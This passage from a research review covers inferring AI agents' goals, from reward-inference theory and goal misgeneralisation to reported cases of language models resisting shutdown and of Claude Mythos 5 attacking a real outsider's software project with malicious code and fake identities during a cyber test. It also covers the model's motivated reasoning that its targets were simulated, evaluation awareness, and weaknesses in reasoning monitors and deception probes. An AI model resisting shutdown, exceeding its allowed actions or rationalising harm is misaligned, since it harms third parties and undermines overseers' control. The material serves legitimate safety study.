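| Always picks the action with the lower reward | 0 | −1 |
| Goes right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes right might value exactly what it does, might dislike going right but always choose what it likes least, or might have no preferences at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and reward function degenerate. Any other reward function also fits the behaviour, since some planner would turn it into going right.

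Watching the agent at more junctions does not help identify its goal, because the observer can always write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does at each junction and 0 to the alternative. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation adds no information.

This matters to anyone who chooses on the agent's behalf. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong direction could earn the agent as much as 2 less than choosing the right one. Tossing a coin limits the worst expected loss to 1, and a helper who knows nothing about the reward cannot guarantee a smaller loss.

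### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists with several explanations for the same data often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. Conversely, someone with a program for the policy can build any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. So, for some small c that depends on the programming language,

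K(any pair that fits) ≥ K(π) − c

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Taking the program's running time into account does not change this.

A sensible account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to separate wants from biases. For instance, it would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it, and it is the weakest part of their case. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might combine wants with a way of pursuing them, and then the sensible pair would be about as short as the policy. A similar argument would count against simplicity in physics, where a "law" that only lists every event fits the data as well as the real laws do.

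The problem of reversed signs is harder to avoid. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the opposite planner and the opposite reward, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program. In a machine, both accounts may even describe the same code. A program that picks the action with the lowest number could be avoiding costs or could be as bad as possible at obtaining rewards, depending on whether we call the number a cost or a reward.

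### What else an observer can use

One remedy is to assume something about the planner. A common assumption is that the agent usually picks the better action and makes more mistakes when the two are close:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(right) − R(left)))

If the agent goes right 90% of the time, the observer will conclude that the difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. This conclusion will be wrong if the agent wants to go left but systematically confuses the two directions. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share assumptions of this kind, which nobody could learn from behaviour alone.

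Testing an agent in a wider range of situations helps with a milder problem, in which two goals would lead to the same actions in every situation seen so far. If the agent is competent, its choice in a situation where they would lead to different actions can distinguish between them.

The observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob is betting as if he has them, and Alice calls. Her call fits two goals. If she wants the money, her program could estimate her chance of winning from the cards, which favour her, and call because the chance is above 50%. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing, it could estimate the chance from his confident betting and call because it is below 50%. An observer who reads the program can tell which goal she has, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning"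 really represents that chance. In a neural network, researchers have to use the methods in the earlier sections to establish what each variable represents.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin gave a reward, so "get the coin" and "go right" worked equally well as goals throughout training. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but does badly, apparently because it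 pursues a different goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that moves and jumps to the right at random. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

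When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues' system produced two candidate goals that both fitted the training levels, and a person chose the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

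The agent's behaviour when the coin is moved is strong evidence against "get the coin" as the goal of a competent agent. It does not establish that the goal is "go right", because the agent might have been heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made that wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

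Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. If so, it can hardly have wanted the coin but failed to recognise it in a new place. They trained a second system to decide when the agent should hand over to an expert. When this system saw the game's images, it asked for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it saw only the agent's internal representation of the game, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with the coin absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. This evidence is indirect, and an earlier layer might represent the coin even if a later one does not.

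The agent may not even have the goal of going right, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce much the same behaviour.

### The maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these agents, which had only found cheese within the 5×5 squares at the top right. The researchers moved the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

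A simple formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the fork or to the corner. Straight-line distance from the fork seemed to matter, in addition to the number of steps. An effect of straight-line distance is odd for an efficient route-finder, because these mazes have only one direct path between any two squares.

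About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16×16 numbers. In eleven channels, the high values followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations of these channels with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

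Another measure gave weaker support. Across all open squares in 30 mazes, the probabilities of the agent's actions changed by an average of 1.26% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in a random place, and by 0.88% when it came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. If the channels held only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero.

The researchers then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They scored such edits by the probability that the agent would go directly to the chosen square, converted to an average per step. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all eleven. An average of 0.65 gives only about a 1% chance of ten correct moves in a row (0.65¹⁰), so the control was far from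 complete. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

Editing these channels not only changed the agent's behaviour but sent the agent where the edit indicated, which random damage would not explain. But the channels seem to hold something closer to a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. Mini and colleagues took the difference between the activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it from the activations as the agent ran. The agent often behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding the difference did not make the agent pursue cheese more, though one might expect it to if the difference represented how much the agent wanted cheese.

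*Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a similar ambiguity in an agent that plays Minecraft. When researchers made a villager stand still under leaves, the agent attacked and often killed the villager. The paper classes this as goal misgeneralisation, but also suggests that the agent mistook the villager for a tree. If so, the error was in the agent's perception, and its goal may have been the usual one.

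Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze network has several goals, which depend on the context. But an agent with a single goal that gives some value to both the cheese and the top-right corner could make many of the same choices. I would describe the network as having competing tendencies to move towards cheese, especially nearby cheese, and towards the top right. The researchers could weaken the first tendency and strengthen the second with separate edits, and both edits worked when combined.

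### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without an explicit model of how the game works. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

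Researchers trained linear classifiers to predict from the agent's activations whether it would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Other classifiers predicted where the agent itself would step. Both kinds did far better than classifiers that saw only the board. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. In some examples, a longer route that would have worked replaced one that would not.

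To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally chose, and a longer one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to indicate the first move of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, depending on which of its three layers they edited.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
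|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, using the classifiers' directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, using random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, using the classifiers' directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, using random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits had to change a series of moves and still leave the agent able to finish the puzzle. That makes them much better evidence of planning than skilful play, which might come from a large collection of learned reactions. During training, the agent also began to benefit from extra time around when its plans became easy to decode. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes largely from individual examples.

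In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these experiments provide a good deal of evidence about the planner, including evidence against an indifferent planner that simply assigns a move to each position. They provide less evidence about the reward, because an agent that valued having boxes on targets would make the same plans as one that valued finishing the level.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers have tried to measure whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path τ through a grid. One treats the system as an agent with some goal R, and the other treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule d:

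p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule in advance. In tests on artificial paths, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, at least in a simple grid. However, the result depends on which goals and rules the researcher lists, and the rules in these tests could respond only to the type of square directly ahead. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

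Consistent choices are another possible sign of a goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. The agents had never faced a choice between two objects in training. There were 24 objects, which formed 276 pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the choices with the formula used above for the agent at the junction, replacing rewards with scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object the agents chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

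Agents trained on one object and then another also kept a preference for features of the first, and reversing the order could change their preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem, because simple attractions to crosses and to red things would also produce them, without any planning. If we reverse the sign of every score and assume that the agent prefers lower scores, the predictions are the same.

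Some limits may apply to any behavioural measure. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in new environments, even if we assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from behaviour or mechanisms. That seems too pessimistic about mechanisms, given how specifically the Sokoban edits changed the agent's plans.

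In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its activations. They had a language model navigate grids towards a goal square, and decoded a rough map from its activations that showed the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such a map can help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal, because a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map.

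Arghal and colleagues also placed a key in grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. They interpret this as a bias towards things that look like goals. But the prompt had explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have picked up the key in case it was useful.

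## Explaining a language model's misconduct by varying its situation

Arghal and colleagues could not tell why their language model took a detour to pick up a useless key, because the prompt had explained what keys were for. An obvious next step would be to delete that explanation and run the model again. Language models suit this kind of experiment because their situation consists mostly of text. A researcher can change one sentence and rerun the scenario a thousand times, without earlier runs affecting later ones.

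The work usually starts with one troubling transcript and a list of explanations that fit it. Suppose a model is solving maths problems, learns that its computer is about to shut down, and interferes with the shutdown. It may have a drive to keep existing. It may put finishing the problems above everything else. Its instructions may have left unclear whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. Or it may have taken the scene for a puzzle. These explanations imply different behaviour in altered versions of the scene.

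| Explanation | A clear order to put the shutdown first | A shutdown that comes after the task | Convincing evidence that the scene is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to keep existing | May still resist | Resists | Resists |
| Zeal for the task | May still resist | Complies | Resists |
| Unclear instructions | Complies | Complies | Resists |
| Belief that it is a puzzle | Depends on the supposed puzzle | Depends on the supposed puzzle | Complies |

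Real cases are harder to interpret because a drive can be too weak to override a clear order, and several causes can operate together. Adding a sentence may also change more than the researcher intended. For instance, telling a model that the danger is real might make it suspect that someone is testing its reaction.

### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown in a scene like this one. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the full study of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. How often models interfered depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction.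 They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini 2.5 Pro in a modified version of the scenario. The model requests maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, so a model that obeys cannot submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

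| Version of the scene | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

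The 7% makes the model look worse than it was, because runs in which it only tried to submit its answers early also counted as failures. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two groups' rates are not comparable.

Gemini writes out its reasoning before it acts. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. The team concluded that the model was trying to complete the task under ambiguous instructions. They regard this as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

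The version in which the shutdown comes after the task is the most informative, because a drive to keep existing should matter just as much after the model has submitted its answers. Yet the model didn't resist in any of 1,000 runs, so the true rate of resistance in this version is unlikely to be much above 0.3%.

The threat of replacement is a weaker test than it seems. The team added it only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so it could not have revealed a mild preference for survival that a clear order overrides. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have been more sensitive. The team also made two changes to the instructions between the 84% and 100% versions. They specified which instruction took priority, and they told the model to keep making requests, because it had sometimes stopped in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown.

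Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. But they disputed that clear instructions fully solve the problem, because some models they tested still resisted after being told that the shutdown instruction took precedence. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the scene, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. Small differences in wording evidently have a large effect, and nobody can test every wording in advance.

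People also disagreed about how reassuring the task explanation is. A model that resists being switched off because it could not then finish its work is using reasoning that applies to almost any goal. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it needs no innate wish to survive. On this view, an instruction that stops the resistance shows only that the model currently gives more weight to instructions than to finishing its work. Members of Google DeepMind's team answered that the source of the goal matters, because the user can limit a goal through the prompt if it came from the prompt, but not if the model carries it from one situation to the next.

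### The July 2026 cyber test

Nobody outside the experiment could come to harm in the shutdown scene. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet and disabled the safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to the software project of a person unconnected with the test, and used fake identities to push for the code to be accepted. The project never accepted it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

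The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. This suggested that the model mistakenly believed the scene was fictional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute did not yet know to what extent the model had believed this.

Unclear instructions were another possible explanation. Because of a configuration error, the instructions in some runs forbade the intended route, which made the task nearly impossible by permitted means. The institute had also given no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that the need for such instructions had not been clear with models that have had alignment training. But Mythos 5 also broke clear rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts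 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions.

### Changing what the model knew

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so from time to time the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, the institute's own inquiry, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited one of these summaries to change what the model knew. They took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, among other things, that the model was on the live internet, that the person was not an authorised target, that the attack would have consequences for real people, and that it would not lead to the protected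 data.

In some runs, the researchers let the model carry on from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the real internet. In others, they asked it directly about the person and the limits of the task. They used nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, and let each model carry on 25 times at each level.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared for further steps in every run. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

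A mistaken belief that the person was fictional cannot easily explain these results, because attacks caused by that belief should have become rarer as the model's answers changed. The direct order, by contrast, had a large effect, as it did in the shutdown scene. Unclear instructions still do not fully explain the attacks, because one of the 16 clarifications had already excluded the person from the authorised targets.

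Eagerness to complete the task fits better, though a model that only wanted to reach the protected data should have dropped a route it knew would not get there. Mythos 5 may have continued partly because the edited summary contradicted itself: its list of next steps still included the attack. Some of the model's persistence may therefore have come from following a plan it had already written. Deleting the plan while keeping the clarifications would test this.

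Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said this would harm real people. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, the mismatch between answers and conduct was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had good reason to think their targets were simulated. But Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions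 while acknowledging a greater possibility of harm.

### Weak reasons for thinking people were simulated

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the person was real, it often gave poor reasons for answering no. In 90% of its answers, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants all the time. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the attack was authorised, which was the point in question. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as signs of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

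The researchers listed 15 such arguments, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. Some of those models were less capable, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reaching a conclusion because it lets the model continue its task.

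The best evidence for this interpretation comes from questioning the model after each turn of its attack. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 more often answered that the person was simulated. The evidence it was collecting did not support that change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 runs, but not its reasoning, and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the person and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in six and supported a link in one.

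The one-sidedness of the 15 arguments is weaker evidence. Because the person was real, a model that merely reasoned badly would also have made most of its visible mistakes by concluding that the person was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model complete tasks, whether or not they were true, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

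### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic investigated the same attack by restarting the original transcript from different points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The share fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. When restarted midway through the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers.

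The 13% can be reconciled with the institute's finding that 16 clarifications made no difference. The institute's summary came from a point when the model had already approached the project, and the replays from that stage hardly responded to edits either. Anthropic suggests that the model had a kind of "momentum", which describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. A model might persist because its own reasoning has persuaded it to attack, or because language models tend to continue the pattern of their text so far.

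The early edit is also hard to interpret because it placed a worry about harm in the model's own reasoning, which supplied both a fact and reflection on it. Adding the same fact to a web page the model reads would separate the two.

### Two accounts of why newer models did better

Both investigations found that Anthropic's newer models attacked much less. Bot Mutiny reports that these models began the attack in 0% to 13% of the replays. The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model stuck on a cybersecurity task could attack an uninvolved third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it wrote down in runs where it did not.

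| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
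| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might behave worse in an easier scenario. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of space for text before the scenario ended.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. The institute is less sure because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In only 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

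Comparing models cannot settle this, because the newer ones differ from Mythos 5 in both training and awareness of being tested. Researchers would have to change one model's awareness while keeping its training fixed, for example by making the scenarios more realistic. They also cannot measure awareness only by counting how often a model writes about being tested. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, Mythos 5 identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, far more than the 2% found by counting. A model may also register a test without mentioning it, which only its internal activity could reveal.

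### When awareness does not improve conduct

Whether a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested depends on what it thinks the test is for. If it suspects someone is checking whether it respects limits, it has a reason to respect them. If it thinks its skill is being tested, it has a reason to try harder, and if it thinks its surroundings are fake, it may conclude that its actions can't hurt anyone.

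Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote that the shutdown notice might be a trick, or that the real puzzle was how to finish the maths despite it. A Google DeepMind researcher compared this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game early may well assume the announcement is part of the game. Here, the model's suspicion that it was being tested made resisting shutdown seem like the right answer.

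GPT-6 Astra is a more extreme example. It correctly stated in 89% of its runs in the institute's scenarios that the results it was receiving were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that these attacks broke the rules of the task even if everything was simulated. Nearly all the runs with attacks also contained reasoning about real-world harm, so the model had not dismissed the possibility of causing it.

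An evaluator could therefore overestimate misconduct in real use when a model misbehaves in a scene it considers fake, or underestimate it when the model behaves well in a scene it considers a test. The researchers recommend taking misconduct seriously even when the model has written that nothing is real. Mythos 5 wrote this about a real person, and OpenAI has reported that in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work is real, a model wrote that it was in a simulation.

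### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

In both cases, the researchers took their first hypothesis from the model's written reasoning and then tested it. Gemini wrote that it had to finish its task, and it stopped resisting shutdown once shutdown no longer conflicted with the task. Mythos 5 wrote that its targets were simulated, but it kept attacking when the evidence indicated that they were real. Both explanations seemed equally plausible, and only the experiments showed that Gemini's reasoning identified something that mattered, while Mythos 5's was a poor guide to the cause.

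Written reasoning may also leave out what a reader is looking for. In the recreations of the July attack, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm. A correct answer about harm shows that a model can work it out when asked, but the model may never have raised the question while it was working. The researchers suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

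Mythos 5 changed its methods to get the malicious code accepted, which is good evidence that it was aiming for acceptance. There is much less evidence that it aimed to hurt anyone. It may have been indifferent to a harm it could have recognised, or it may not have thought about the harm at all, and either would explain its conduct.

Developers often show only another model's summary of the reasoning, which adds a further source of error. In some of the recreations, between 15% and 45% of the summarised transcripts contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the summarising model, not the model under test. Someone relying on the summaries could have wrongly concluded that the attacking model had moral qualms. The researchers used the full text when they analysed the reasoning.

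In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, the company's automated monitor would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. This can happen even when a model isn't trying to fool the monitor, because everything it writes after reaching a convenient false conclusion can look innocent. The researchers nevertheless say they could not have understood the July attack without the written reasoning, which gave them specific claims to test.

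### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, had signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been inventing a name for it, or signing about the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of the signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

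Summerfield and colleagues argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too quick to see human traits, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. They see the same faults in research on scheming, where a striking transcript can attract more attention than a comparison with a control condition.

The studies of shutdown resistance and of Mythos 5 answer part of this criticism because they report rates over many runs and compare altered versions of the same scene. Palisade's researchers also accept that demonstrating a behaviour is different from understanding it. They add that it matters how long someone searched for a prompt that produces the behaviour, since a long enough search will turn up almost anything. They say they found shutdown resistance on about their second attempt.

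Anecdotes also count for more in safety research than in research on ape language. An ape that signs all day will sometimes produce an apt pair of signs by chance, so one such pair is weak evidence of language. But a single attack by a model on a real person can do damage whatever caused it, and it shows that the safeguards in place failed to prevent the attack.

The complaint about theory is harder to answer. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, and Järviniemi and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. One way to test it would be to write a scene in which Mythos 5 could finish its task only if the person were real. If it then made bad arguments that the person was real, its conclusions would be changing to suit the task. If it still argued that the person was simulated, a general tendency to suspect simulations would be the simpler explanation.

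## Using internal signals as evidence of what a model intended

The investigations of Mythos 5 could not establish whether the model had ignored the harm its attack might do or had never considered it. If the model's activations differ between the two cases, a researcher could examine them to find out which had occurred.

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives questions such as what a model intended more priority than its older aim of breaking whole networks into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also notes that investigations of real incidents often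 depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but they don't show that activations can provide it.

### Where a "deception" direction comes from

Many deception detectors are probing classifiers, trained on examples labelled honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe that does not require the model to deceive anyone. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, then insert a sentence as its response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They repeat this with the same sentence, but tell the model to pretend to be a deceptive person. They record the activations on each token except the last five, so that the classifier cannot rely on whether the sentence turns out to be true. The classifier then learns to predict which instruction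 the model received.

The labels therefore record an instruction to pretend. If that instruction makes the model act a part without trying to mislead anyone, the classifier will find a direction for acting. Testing it on more examples labelled in the same way will not reveal the mistake, because the new labels share it. To avoid this problem, researchers need examples that they know from other evidence to be deceptive.

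Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these classifiers on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They measured performance by the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. The usual instructions averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Picking the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On a dataset that puts the model under pressure to contradict facts it knows, the usual instructions gave 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

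Classifiers trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations clearly differed between honest and deceptive responses, but the deception may not have caused the difference.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive, and that developers should choose a detector for the particular kind of deception they fear. The fact that wording matters also supports a less encouraging interpretation, that the detector finds whatever the person who wrote the instructions had in mind. Earlier detectors of this kind often flagged fiction and role play.

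In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A detector could do well on this test just by responding to the instructions that set up the character, so they also placed true and false answers after identical instructions. Many of the detectors failed this second test.

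To find out what the detectors were tracking, researchers built datasets in which the false answer had another property that usually accompanies true answers. In one, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer appeared as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so a detector that tracks obedience to instructions would rate the false answer as more honest. In a second, earlier examples made a false answer the more likely continuation. In a third, the model played a character who privately believed the false answer. Each of the eight detectors failed at least one test.

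A new classifier passed all three. Its training data included answers that conflicted with the instructions, so better examples help, but only against confusions that someone has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer while playing a flat-earther as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That definition is sensible for protecting users from false statements, but a detector that meets it will also flag a model that is only playing a role.

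### Reflexes, role play and changed beliefs

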